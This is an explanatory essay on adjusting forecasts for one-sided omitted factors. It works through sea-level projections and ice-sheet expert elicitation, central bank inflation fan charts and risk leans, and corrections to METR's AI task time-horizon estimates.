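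In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) checked how well this worked in five regional assessments that used the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author on the team to explain them. Four teams read the likely range as having a 90% probability, and none read it as the IPCC had intended. Four made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason. Most of these teams apparently knew about the ice loss from other sources, and a planner without that knowledge would have had only the numbers.

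### Asking experts for the missing number

Bamber was one of the researchers who thought the missing term needed a distribution. In 2018, he and four colleagues gathered estimates from 22 ice-sheet specialists at two-day workshops, one in Washington and one near London (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*). Each expert gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for snowfall, melt runoff and ice discharge in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at four dates and for two levels of warming.

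The experts also answered 16 questions from their field whose answers the organisers could check. If an expert's ranges are well judged, about 5% of the true values should fall below their 5th percentiles, 45% between their 5th and 50th, and so on. Only eight of the 22 experts did well enough to count in the final result, and the more accurate and precise of them received more weight. These are their combined estimates for 2100, measured from 2000.

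| | 2 °C of warming | 5 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, 5th percentile | 3 cm | 7 cm |
| Ice sheets, median | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| Ice sheets, mean | 32 cm | 67 cm |
| Ice sheets, 95th percentile | 81 cm | 178 cm |
| Total sea-level rise, median | 69 cm | 111 cm |
| Total sea-level rise, 5th to 95th percentile | 36 to 126 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

For roughly comparable warming, the 2013 report had put the ice sheets' median contribution at 19 cm, with a likely range of 6 to 35 cm. The experts therefore raised the median, and raised the upper end by much more. Both of their 5th percentiles were still slightly below the 7.6 cm that ice loss at the 2000–2010 rate would add by 2100, because extra snow in Antarctica might make up for faster melting and flow elsewhere.

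The team also asked the experts how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. For 2300 with 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentile of the three ice sheets' total contribution is 8.2 m if they behave independently and 9.7 m with the links the experts described. Adding the ice sheets' separate 95th percentiles gives 12.1 m. Anyone combining several one-sided omissions also has to judge whether the bad cases would occur together.

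### The argument over giving it a probability

Bamber and colleagues argue that people building sea walls need the upper tail of the projections, and that a likely range alone gives them a poor picture of the risk. A cost-benefit analysis also needs a probability distribution.

The argument against giving a number is that it would imply knowledge nobody has. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* accepts expert probabilities when organisers can test the experts against known data, but notes that this is hard for events no one has observed. Physicists were overconfident even about the speed of light and the mass of the electron. Le Cozannet and colleagues, whom that paper cites, think expert knowledge about future sea level is compatible with too many distributions to justify choosing one. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform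 projections about Antarctic ice sheet* gives this objection some numerical support. It fitted three distribution shapes to the same expert judgements, and the projected Antarctic contribution changed considerably, especially in the tails.

The calibration questions only partly answer this objection. They identify experts who can state honest ranges for quantities already measured, but those experts may not know how West Antarctica will behave in 2090 without its ice shelves. However, the objection applies much more to the far tail than to the middle of the distribution, as in the arrival-date example. A planner could reasonably use the experts' median to shift a central projection while treating their 178 cm figure as a scenario to test designs against.

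The IPCC's 2021 report partly accommodated both sides. It combined several distributions in a probability box. If one method puts the 83rd percentile at 1.0 m and another puts it at 1.6 m, the box shows 1.0 to 1.6 m at that percentile, so readers can see the disagreement and nobody has to decide how much weight each method deserves. A medium-confidence box covered only processes that the mainstream ice models could handle, and supplied the likely range. A low-confidence box added the 2019 elicitation and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse.

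They then drew a dashed curve on the main chart, taken from the upper part of the low-confidence box for very high emissions. They called it a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, in which the poorly understood processes together could add more than a metre by 2100. This put the omitted process where readers would look, unlike the caveats of 2007 and 2013. The label is unfortunate, because many readers will assume that the scientists think the outcome improbable. The IPCC defines such an outcome as one whose probability is low *or not well known*, and for ice collapse the second meaning is the relevant one. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2021 chapter, say that nobody has yet established whether the new format works better.

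### Ice cliffs, and seawater under the ice

Much of the upper end of the projected range came from one hypothesis. If an ice shelf breaks up, it may expose a cliff too tall to support its own weight. The cliff would collapse and expose another behind it, causing a self-sustaining retreat. The one model that included this process assumed that cliffs start to fail at 80 m above the water, and it projected up to 1 m of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100. Its developers later cut that to about 0.35 m.

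Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, tested the idea on Thwaites Glacier, one of West Antarctica's largest, using three ice models and a newer rule for how cliffs break. Under this rule, cliffs up to 135 m are stable, and above that height, taller cliffs break away faster. They removed all the floating ice at once and ran the models for a century, and in all three the glacier's front stayed near its starting position. They then forced the glacier to retreat for 50 years into a deeper basin, where its cliffs would be taller, and removed the floating ice again. The glacier retreated slightly and stopped. Without its floating shelf, the ice flows faster and thins, which lowers the cliff before the collapse can sustain itself. The ice would have had to break off 25 times faster to start an unstoppable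 retreat.

This is good evidence against the worst projections for this century, but the new rule probably understates how fast cliffs break, and the models left out ordinary iceberg production. The result also doesn't rule out the older concern that ice could retreat into deeper basins as it floats off its bed. Bamber's experts gave their answers when the 1 m estimate was recent, and the team thought that work on ice cliffs had probably helped raise the high values. The same exercise today might well put less probability on very high values.

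Including other missing processes has raised projected ice loss. Most models treat the edge where a glacier starts to float as a sharp line, but satellites show seawater pushing several kilometres under Thwaites with the tides. *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model* (Poinelli, Rignot and colleagues, 2026) added melting in this zone. Without it, the model projected 8 mm of sea-level rise from Thwaites by 2100. A 3 km zone, which best fit the glacier's history, gave 19 mm, and a 5 km zone, closer to recent satellite observations, gave 30 mm. The average in an earlier comparison of many models was 15 mm. The paper presents its figures as a lower-bound scenario because the model held the climate constant. Water draining under the ice may matter more in the long run. *Subglacial water amplifies Antarctic contributions to sea-level rise*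 compared several ways of representing the water's pressure, and one of them made the projected ice flux from the basin containing Thwaites nearly ten times larger by 2300 than the others.

The cliff research lowers the upper estimate by tens of centimetres, and the seawater research raises the central estimate by one or two. Neither casts doubt on the direction of the omitted term, because a cliff that doesn't collapse has no effect on sea level. The direction of Antarctica's total effect this century remains uncertain, because extra snowfall counteracts faster ice flow and the models disagree about which is larger. The evidence is clearer over longer periods. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) points to the last warm period between ice ages, about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation and the sea was probably several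 metres higher. This supports the direction but gives little indication of how much of the rise could occur by 2100.

### How the early projections did

The oldest projections have done well overall. In 1996 the IPCC's most likely value for sea-level rise over the following three decades was 8 cm, and satellites measured 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*, which reports a comparison by researchers at Tulane University. The ice-sheet part was 2 cm too low, so the rest of the projection must have been about 1 cm too high, and the two errors partly cancelled. Correcting only the ice-sheet error would have raised the projection to about 10 cm, making it about 1 cm too high instead of 1 cm too low.

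Later comparisons did not all find errors in the same direction. The models behind the 2007 report gave a rise of 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003, when the observed rate was 1.8 mm, even though their total already included the observed loss from the ice sheets. Rahmstorf thought this made it plausible, though not proven, that they would also underestimate future rise. *A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026) checked the 2013 report's regional projections against satellite data. The two agreed within the 90% interval over 96% of the ocean's area. For the part of the rise that comes from added water, the projections tended to be too high where they erred. A correction carried over from the 1990s would probably have increased that error.

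These decades are also a weak test of the process that the 2007 projections left out, because most of its effect would come later. In the simulations by Poinelli and colleagues, 2038 is the earliest that Thwaites breaks free of the seabed ridge now holding it.

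## Economic forecasts whose risks lean to one side

Central banks forecast inflation and growth several times a year, and many also state which way they expect to be wrong. Economists can therefore compare the stated direction with what happened, which nobody can yet do for a sea-level projection for 2100. A bank might say, for example, that the risks to inflation are "to the upside". Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011), in *How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?*, surveyed the practice and found that at most banks this means inflation is more likely to be above the published forecast than below it.

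A forecaster who believes the outcome is more likely to fall on one side of their median estimate should move the estimate toward that side. The banks avoid this inconsistency because almost all of them publish the mode, the single most likely value, which differs from the median in a lopsided distribution.

### The fan chart and its three centres

Between 1993 and 1995 the Bank of England drew its inflation forecast as a line inside a shaded band, whose width was based on its past forecast errors. *Inflation fan charts and different dimensions of uncertainty* (Kowalczyk, 2013) reports that readers kept focusing on the line, and that many took the edges of the band for absolute limits. In February 1996 the Bank replaced the band with a fan chart, which shades a range of outcomes by probability and can be wider on one side.

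The distribution behind the fan is a two-piece normal. It joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another, scaled so that they meet at the peak. With the mode at μ, a spread of σ₁ below it and σ₂ above it, the density at x is

A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₁²) if x is below μ, and A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₂²) if x is above μ,

where A = √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂). Two useful results follow. The chance of an outcome above the mode is σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean exceeds the mode by √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), or about 0.8 times the difference between the spreads.

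Kowalczyk gives an example inflation forecast for two years ahead, with a mode of 3.1% and a spread of 0.6 points below the mode and 1.2 points above it.

| Centre | Inflation | Chance that inflation is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.10% | 67% |
| Median | 3.48% | 50% |
| Mean | 3.58% | 46% |

A bank that publishes 3.1% with this fan expects its headline number to be too low by 0.48 points on average. It leaves the printed figure unchanged and shifts the range, much as the NIST guidelines do for an uncorrected instrument. The correction appears only in the fan, so a reader who copies just the 3.1% into a budget leaves it out.

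The central banks mostly estimate the lean by judging what might cause it. In 1997 several British building societies became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank of England assumed that members would spend only a small part of the money in the first year. It thought they were much more likely to spend more than this than to spend less, so it declared an upside risk to consumer spending. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, asked experts for the lean in each variable that affects inflation, then added these up, weighting each by its effect on inflation. For example, if the mean oil price is 10% above its mode and each 1% rise in the oil price adds 0.03 percentage points to inflation, oil contributes 0.3 percentage points to the gap between the mean and mode of the inflation forecast.

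Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld also list reasons a bank might state a lean. News may arrive after the staff have fixed the central forecast. The forecast may rest on an assumption nobody fully believes, such as a constant exchange rate, or recent errors may suggest a bias that the staff are reluctant to correct fully. In each of these cases, the uncertainty about the model output is one-sided. But a committee may also use the lean to placate a minority that disagreed with the forecast, or to hint at a change in interest rates, and then we have less reason to expect the lean to predict anything.

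### Does the stated lean predict the error?

Only the Bank of England and the Riksbank had published enough numerical leans to test. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld used the Bank's inflation forecasts from early 1998 to mid-2010, for the current quarter and each of the next eight, and 27 Riksbank reports from 1999 to 2006, for horizons up to 21 months. With s for the forecast's standard deviation, they estimated

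(inflation − mode) / s = α + β × (mean − mode) / s + random error.

β is 1 if the stated leans are right in direction and size, and 0 if they carry no information. The researchers also ran a cruder test of only whether inflation landed on the stated side. The table gives the results for the Bank of England at every second horizon, with percentages calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Quarters ahead | β | Inflation above the mode after a stated downside risk | Inflation above the mode after a stated upside risk |
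|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | 57% | 47% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 86% | 53% |
| 4 | −0.52 | 71% | 33% |
| 6 | −0.30 | 60% | 35% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 42% | 44% |

The last column should be higher than the one before it, but it is higher at only one of the nine horizons, eight quarters, where the gap is two percentage points. At three quarters, inflation exceeded the central forecast every time the Bank had warned of a downside risk. The two economists could reject β = 1 at every horizon except eight quarters, and when they analysed that horizon separately, the favourable estimate became −0.46. They concluded that it was questionable whether such risk forecasts mean anything.

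The Riksbank's record supports few firm conclusions. The estimates of β ranged from −3.97 to 1.97, and at the longest horizon, dropping a single report changed the estimate from 0.27 to −1.06.

Even the Bank of England's twelve years of forecasts are a small sample. At each horizon only 22 to 32 forecasts leaned to one side, and the percentages imply that just seven of them leaned downwards at horizons up to a year. Suppose a bank's forecasts always leaned as far as Kowalczyk's example, about the largest lean either bank published, and the lean was always correct. Two thirds of outcomes would then fall above the mode. A researcher who counted only how many outcomes fell on each side would need about 70 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. If the upper spread were only a quarter larger than the lower one, 56% of outcomes would fall above the mode,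 and the researcher would need more than 600 forecasts. In a companion paper, *Evaluating macroeconomic risk forecasts* (2011), the same researchers acknowledge that tests of this kind have at best moderate power in the samples available.

The forecasts aren't independent either. From 1997 to 1999 the Bank warned quarter after quarter that inflation might overshoot because sterling might fall sharply. Sterling didn't fall, and the mode turned out closer to the truth than the mean, but these repeated errors came from a single mistaken judgement about the exchange rate. So there is a fairly good case that the Bank's leans were wrong as stated, but a weaker one that they contained no information at all.

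A correct lean might also not show up in the errors. A bank that fears high inflation can raise interest rates, and inflation may then stay close to the forecast even though the fear was justified. Since interest rates take time to work, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld reasoned that this would lower β at longer horizons. They found no such decline, but they had only nine noisy estimates for one bank and eight for the other. Charemza, Díaz and Makarova (2015), in *Ex-post Inflation Forecast Uncertainty and Skew Normal Distribution*, built a distribution of errors that assumes policymakers act on private warnings about inflation. In many of the 38 countries they studied, it fitted the errors better than some other skewed distributions. This makes the explanation plausible but does not show how much of the Bank of England's result it accounts for.

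The evidence about growth is somewhat more encouraging. Iseringhausen, Petrella and Theodoridis (2025) extracted a common lean from a large set of euro-area surveys and found that it can improve forecasts of the risks to economic activity. Pooling many series helped reduce the noise. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld had suggested that risks to growth might be easier to forecast, because a forecaster could state upside risks in recessions and downside risks in expansions.

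### Forces that the model ignored

Armstrong and Collopy got a far clearer result with far less knowledge of each case. Across all of their roughly 4,000 forecasts, the errors did not lean to either side. But when they selected only the forecasts whose trend ran against the expected direction, 81% of the errors fell on the expected side.

"Growth" and "decay" forces push a quantity up or down regardless of its recent trend, and for these, 85% of errors went in the expected direction. "Opposing" forces push against the current trend, as when managers run down stocks that have grown too large. These are harder to identify, and 71% of errors went in the expected direction. The errors were also large. The typical forecast was 20% too low when the extrapolation pointed down for a series with growth forces, and 26% too high when it pointed up for a series with decay forces.

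For growing series, Armstrong and Collopy suggest that the forecaster drop the trend from the forecast, use past errors to build a range that is symmetric on the log scale, and then move the whole range up by 20%. If the forecast without a trend is 100 and past errors give a range from 67 to 150, a factor of 1.5 each way, the shifted range is centred at 120 and runs from 80 to 180. The 20% comes from the same series that revealed the problem, and Armstrong and Collopy didn't test how often the shifted ranges would contain the outcome in new series.

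The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong and Collopy's method extended past numbers mechanically and used no information about markets or technology, so a forecaster could add information just by reading a series' title. A central bank's staff have already put the forces they know about into the central forecast, using models, surveys and their own judgement. Their stated lean has to capture what is left over, which is smaller and much harder to see. Similarly, a person who adjusts a model for a force it plainly omits is adding information, while a person who adjusts an expert's forecast for a force the expert has considered can only correct for what the expert missed.

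### Learning the lean from a few past errors

A forecaster with a track record could estimate the lean from past errors, without a causal explanation. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, considered this for the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation in those countries. They compared two ways of turning the previous 11 years of errors into a range.

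The first method ignores the signs of the errors. To get an 80% range, it takes the third-largest of the 11 errors and extends the range by that amount on both sides of the forecast. The second method keeps the signs and sets the two ends separately, which amounts to using the second-lowest and second-highest errors. If the forecasts have been too low, this range moves up.

In data from 1990 to 2012, the signed ranges contained the outcome less often than the symmetric ones, sometimes by about 10 percentage points, and often fell well short of their stated confidence. Becker and her colleagues chose the symmetric method. But the two methods did about equally well on a score that also rewards narrow ranges, so the main problem with the signed ranges was that their stated confidence was too high.

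Much of that shortfall comes from having only 11 past errors. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 12 places in the ranking. The signed method's range runs from the second-lowest past error to the second-highest, so it contains the next error with a probability of 8/12, or 67%. The symmetric method's range extends to the third-largest absolute error in each direction, which gives a probability of 9/12, or 75%. Both are below 80%, but the signed method loses more because it has to estimate two ends from the same few errors. The symmetric method's 75% holds even if the errors lean to one side, although the misses will then be concentrated on one side.

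Errors in a small sample can also lean to one side by chance. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, at least eight of 11 will share a sign 23% of the time. A signed 50% range can then lie entirely above or below its forecast. Becker and colleagues list this as a drawback because users may find it unintuitive. It matters little when the bias is real, since a large bias should put the whole range to one side of the original forecast, but it is a serious problem when the shift is due to chance in a sample of 11 errors.

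The other difficulty is that forecasters see their own past errors and can correct for them. If their forecasts were a full point too low for years and they have just raised them by a point, the last 11 errors will still all be on the low side. Anyone who adds the old correction to the new forecast will then overshoot by a point.

The Bank of England's inflation forecast errors recently changed direction. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above forecasts from mid-2021, and the Bank acknowledges in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) that its medium-term forecasts then repeatedly proved too low. But in his speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, describes inflation repeatedly coming in below forecast from February 2025 to February 2026. He partly blames the practice of basing forecasts on market interest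 rates. Raising the 2025 forecasts to correct for the errors of 2022 to 2024 would have made the forecasts less accurate.

### Leaving the tails blank

Extreme errors are the hardest part of any of these distributions to estimate, and a few of them can determine the fitted skew. Mitchell and Weale (2022), in *Censored Density Forecasts*, propose describing only the central part of the distribution. A forecaster might give a full curve for the middle 90% of outcomes and state only that the rest have a combined 10% chance, without estimating how extreme they could be.

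They point out that the Bank of England's fan charts had always worked this way, though most people who evaluated them overlooked it. The shading covered only 90% of the probability. In Kowalczyk's example, the shortest range with a 90% chance of containing inflation runs from 2.1% to 5.1%. Inflation has a 3.3% chance of falling below that range and a 6.7% chance of rising above it, so the forecast can still lean to one side while leaving both tails blank.

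To fit such a forecast to past errors, Mitchell and Weale count how many errors lie in the outer region but ignore their size. The fitted curve determines which errors are in that region, but it also depends on which errors are treated this way, so they search for limits consistent with both. They tried this on growth forecasts by the Bank of England (84 errors up to 2020) and the US Federal Reserve (163 errors up to 2014). The fitted curves were much more stable after shocks such as the pandemic than curves fitted to the full size of every error, and censored forecasts did better than the Bank of England's published ones.

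This suits a forecaster who trusts the direction and the middle of a distribution but not its far end, as many ice-sheet researchers did. But nobody can calculate a mean from it without making an assumption about the unspecified upper tail. If inflation in that tail averages 5.6%, as the two-piece normal implies, the mean in the example is 3.6%. If it averages 10%, the mean is 3.9%. Someone setting a budget for average costs therefore has to specify the tail, which isn't necessary if they only need the chance of inflation exceeding 5%.

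The Bank has since dropped the fan chart. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and judged the charts conceptually weak and little noticed by the public, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor defends the old chart because it at least showed when risks were lopsided, but concedes that the Bank sometimes got the skew wrong. Without the chart, the Bank can still say in words which way the risks lean, but readers have to estimate the size of the skew themselves.

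### A forecast with no past errors

All these tests judge a long run of forecasts, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether a lean was justified. In July 2026 the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) called strong inflationary pressure a greater risk than weak pressure. By November the Bank had raised its forecast for inflation at the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%, according to TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026). The revision was in the expected direction, but it isn't yet an outcome, and even an outcome on that side would prove little. If a good lean is right two thirds of the time and a worthless lean is right half the time, a reader who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be 57% confident that the lean is good after one hit, and 40% confident after one miss.

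Someone making a one-off forecast can check whether the model's output already reflects the force in question. If the model only extrapolates past data and the force is strong and lasting, the evidence favours a shift. If experts have already adjusted for the force, a further shift needs a specific reason to think they adjusted too little. The central banks' failure to predict quarterly inflation errors doesn't make every claim about direction uninformative, and Armstrong and Collopy's 81% isn't evidence for a claim about an unrelated technology.

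The economic methods give almost no help in estimating the size of an error to a forecaster who has no record of past errors. The 20% shift describes annual series such as car production. Becker and her colleagues need past errors to draw any range, and Mitchell and Weale need them to fit even the middle of theirs. A forecaster without that record has to estimate the size from how the omitted force works, or else publish the forecast as an upper or lower bound.

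## METR's measure of how long a task AI can do

A forecaster with no record of past errors can still change a model's assumptions one at a time and see how far the output moves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in March 2026 with its time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes successfully half the time. Many forecasts of when AI will do a researcher's job start from this number. Most of the changes lowered the estimates for the newest AI models.

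### From passes and failures to hours

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the lengths are expert estimates, because METR had no usable human times for those tasks. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the AI takes.

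METR assumes that the chance of success falls as the task's length t rises, along a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

It then finds the h and β that best fit each model's passes and failures. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the chance to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

When β is larger, success falls more steeply with task length and the two horizons are closer together. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

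A model with a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length can still pass some of them every time and fail others every time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always passed about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

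### One flaw, two opposite errors

AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A steep curve gives such a failure almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve to assign it a higher one. METR's reviewer tested this effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The change lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 hours and raised the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to over two hours.

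The two curves, with β at about 0.6 and 0.95, cross at a task length of 5.5 hours, where both give a 61% chance of success. The flatter curve is lower for shorter tasks and higher for longer ones, so it makes the 80% time horizon too short and the 50% time horizon too long. A forecaster who knows only that the curve is too flat can't tell whether a time horizon is too short or too long without knowing which success rate it uses.

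METR had accidentally made this flaw worse by penalizing steep curves in its fitting procedure until March 2026. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The review then tried other curves and examined other weak points. The table shows how each correction would change recent models' horizons.

| Correction | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
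| Remove noise from task lengths | Down by perhaps 30% (0 to 60%) | Up by perhaps 20% (0 to 50%) |
| Count tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours | Down by 10 to 15% | Little change |
| Leave out public tasks | Opus 4.6 down 40%, most others within 10% either way | Down for most recent models |

The first row has the best evidence. The reviewer repeatedly hid a family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the hidden family. A logistic curve with the same β for every AI model predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that this shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

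Noise in the task lengths biases the measure in a clear direction, but the size of the bias is very uncertain. The review estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. No task in the suite is listed at over 30 hours, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 10-hour task than an underestimated 40-hour one. If the longest tasks are shorter than listed, the models that pass them have shorter horizons than measured.

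To estimate the size of the error, the reviewer added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. But doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, which is why the range for the reduction is 0 to 60%. For models from before late 2025, the correction to the 50% horizon was small.

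The 40% cut from leaving out public tasks may be random error. A model might do well on these tasks because it saw them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and the reviewer found no sign of memorisation. Most of the change came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. The reviewer suspects that the cut mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, a forecaster has no reason to shift their estimate by 40%.

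### Whether the corrections add up

Three corrections each cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 30 to 40%. The review also applied all three at once, so we can compare the true combined effect with the estimates from two shortcuts.

| Correction to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| Noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
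| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| All three, adding the percentages | below zero | −106% |
| All three, multiplying the effects | about 3 h 10 min | −73% |
| All three, applied together | 5 h 36 min | −53% |

Adding the percentages gives an impossible answer, and compounding them still lowers the horizon far too much. The corrections overlap because they all address problems caused by the scarcity of evidence about long tasks. For example, once every model has the same slope, removing the noise lowers the horizon by only another 6%. This is the double counting that the NIST guidelines warn about, and a forecaster can't remove it without rerunning the model with the corrections applied together.

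Removing noise raises the 80% horizon and leaving out public tasks lowers it, so the two corrections nearly cancel. With both, the five curves compared in the review give 61 to 71 minutes, whereas the uncorrected figure was about 70.

The review left out at least one correction that would raise the horizons. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, partly because many failed for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. But some failed because the task was hard, and leaving them out makes such tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that including the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If that carried over in full, it would bring Opus 4.6 from 5.6 hours back up to between 7 and 8. Nobody has fitted this correction jointly with the other corrections, so it may overlap with them too. METR also averages task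 times with the geometric mean, and one of the method's main authors at METR calculates that the arithmetic mean would make the average times about 25% longer.

So the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was probably too high, but the case for halving it is weak. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The resulting error has no known direction, and it often changes an estimate by a factor of two either way. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's published interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which includes all of the corrected values above.

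### When the tasks run out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and estimated that its 50% horizon was "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The logistic curve needs failures to locate the point where success falls to one half. If a model passes most of the long tasks, horizons of 20 and 50 hours fit the results almost equally well. The interval therefore extends further above the estimate (a factor of 3.4) than below it (a factor of 1.9). The long tasks are also the least reliable. METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks included 31 that were 8 hours or longer, but METR had human times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest.

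"At least 16 hours" therefore isn't a strict lower bound. The interval extends down to 8.5 hours, and the flaws in METR's review would make the estimate too high. The ceiling has the opposite effect, because it prevents METR from measuring how far above 16 hours the horizon might be. Nothing published shows which effect is larger for this model.

One response is to use the 80% horizon. After the Mythos result, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, well within the range of task lengths in the suite. But METR estimates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the lack of long tasks can still distort the 80% figure by skewing the curve's slope.

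The other response is to write longer tasks. METR did this in November 2026 for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Progress continued exponentially where a program could check the answer, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement (summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

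The unit also becomes less clear for longer tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. One of the method's main developers asks whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone, and says METR's tasks can't be used to settle the question. Even in the existing suite, equal proportional increases in task length don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

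### Tidy tasks and real work

People also dispute how well the horizon reflects AI's usefulness at work. METR writes clear instructions for its tasks and needs answers that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of further differences from ordinary jobs. For instance, METR's tasks don't involve coordinating with other agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR has found that AI does worse on the messier tasks in its suite, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

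The way developers build benchmarks adds to this. They mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which may favour skills that AI is about to learn. AI companies also train their models on automatically graded problems, so a benchmark of such problems tests what the models have practised. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

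In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark horizons with data AI companies had released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he puts the real-work horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmarks would imply horizons 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours.

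The direction of this gap is convincing, but several factors contribute to its size. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that a five-point increase doubles the 80% horizon. The two sides of the comparison also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and an experienced employee could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, messiness and everything else would have to explain only a factor of three or four. Errors in METR's curve fitting probably explain little of the gap, since correcting the curve and the noise raises the 80% horizon and would widen the gap.

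Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which matters more to a forecaster because the forecast date then moves further back each year. A constant gap of a factor of 33 is five doublings, so it would move the date back by a fixed 20 months if horizons double every four months.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published that month, is the main evidence. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. The rate for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a rough comparison.

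| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

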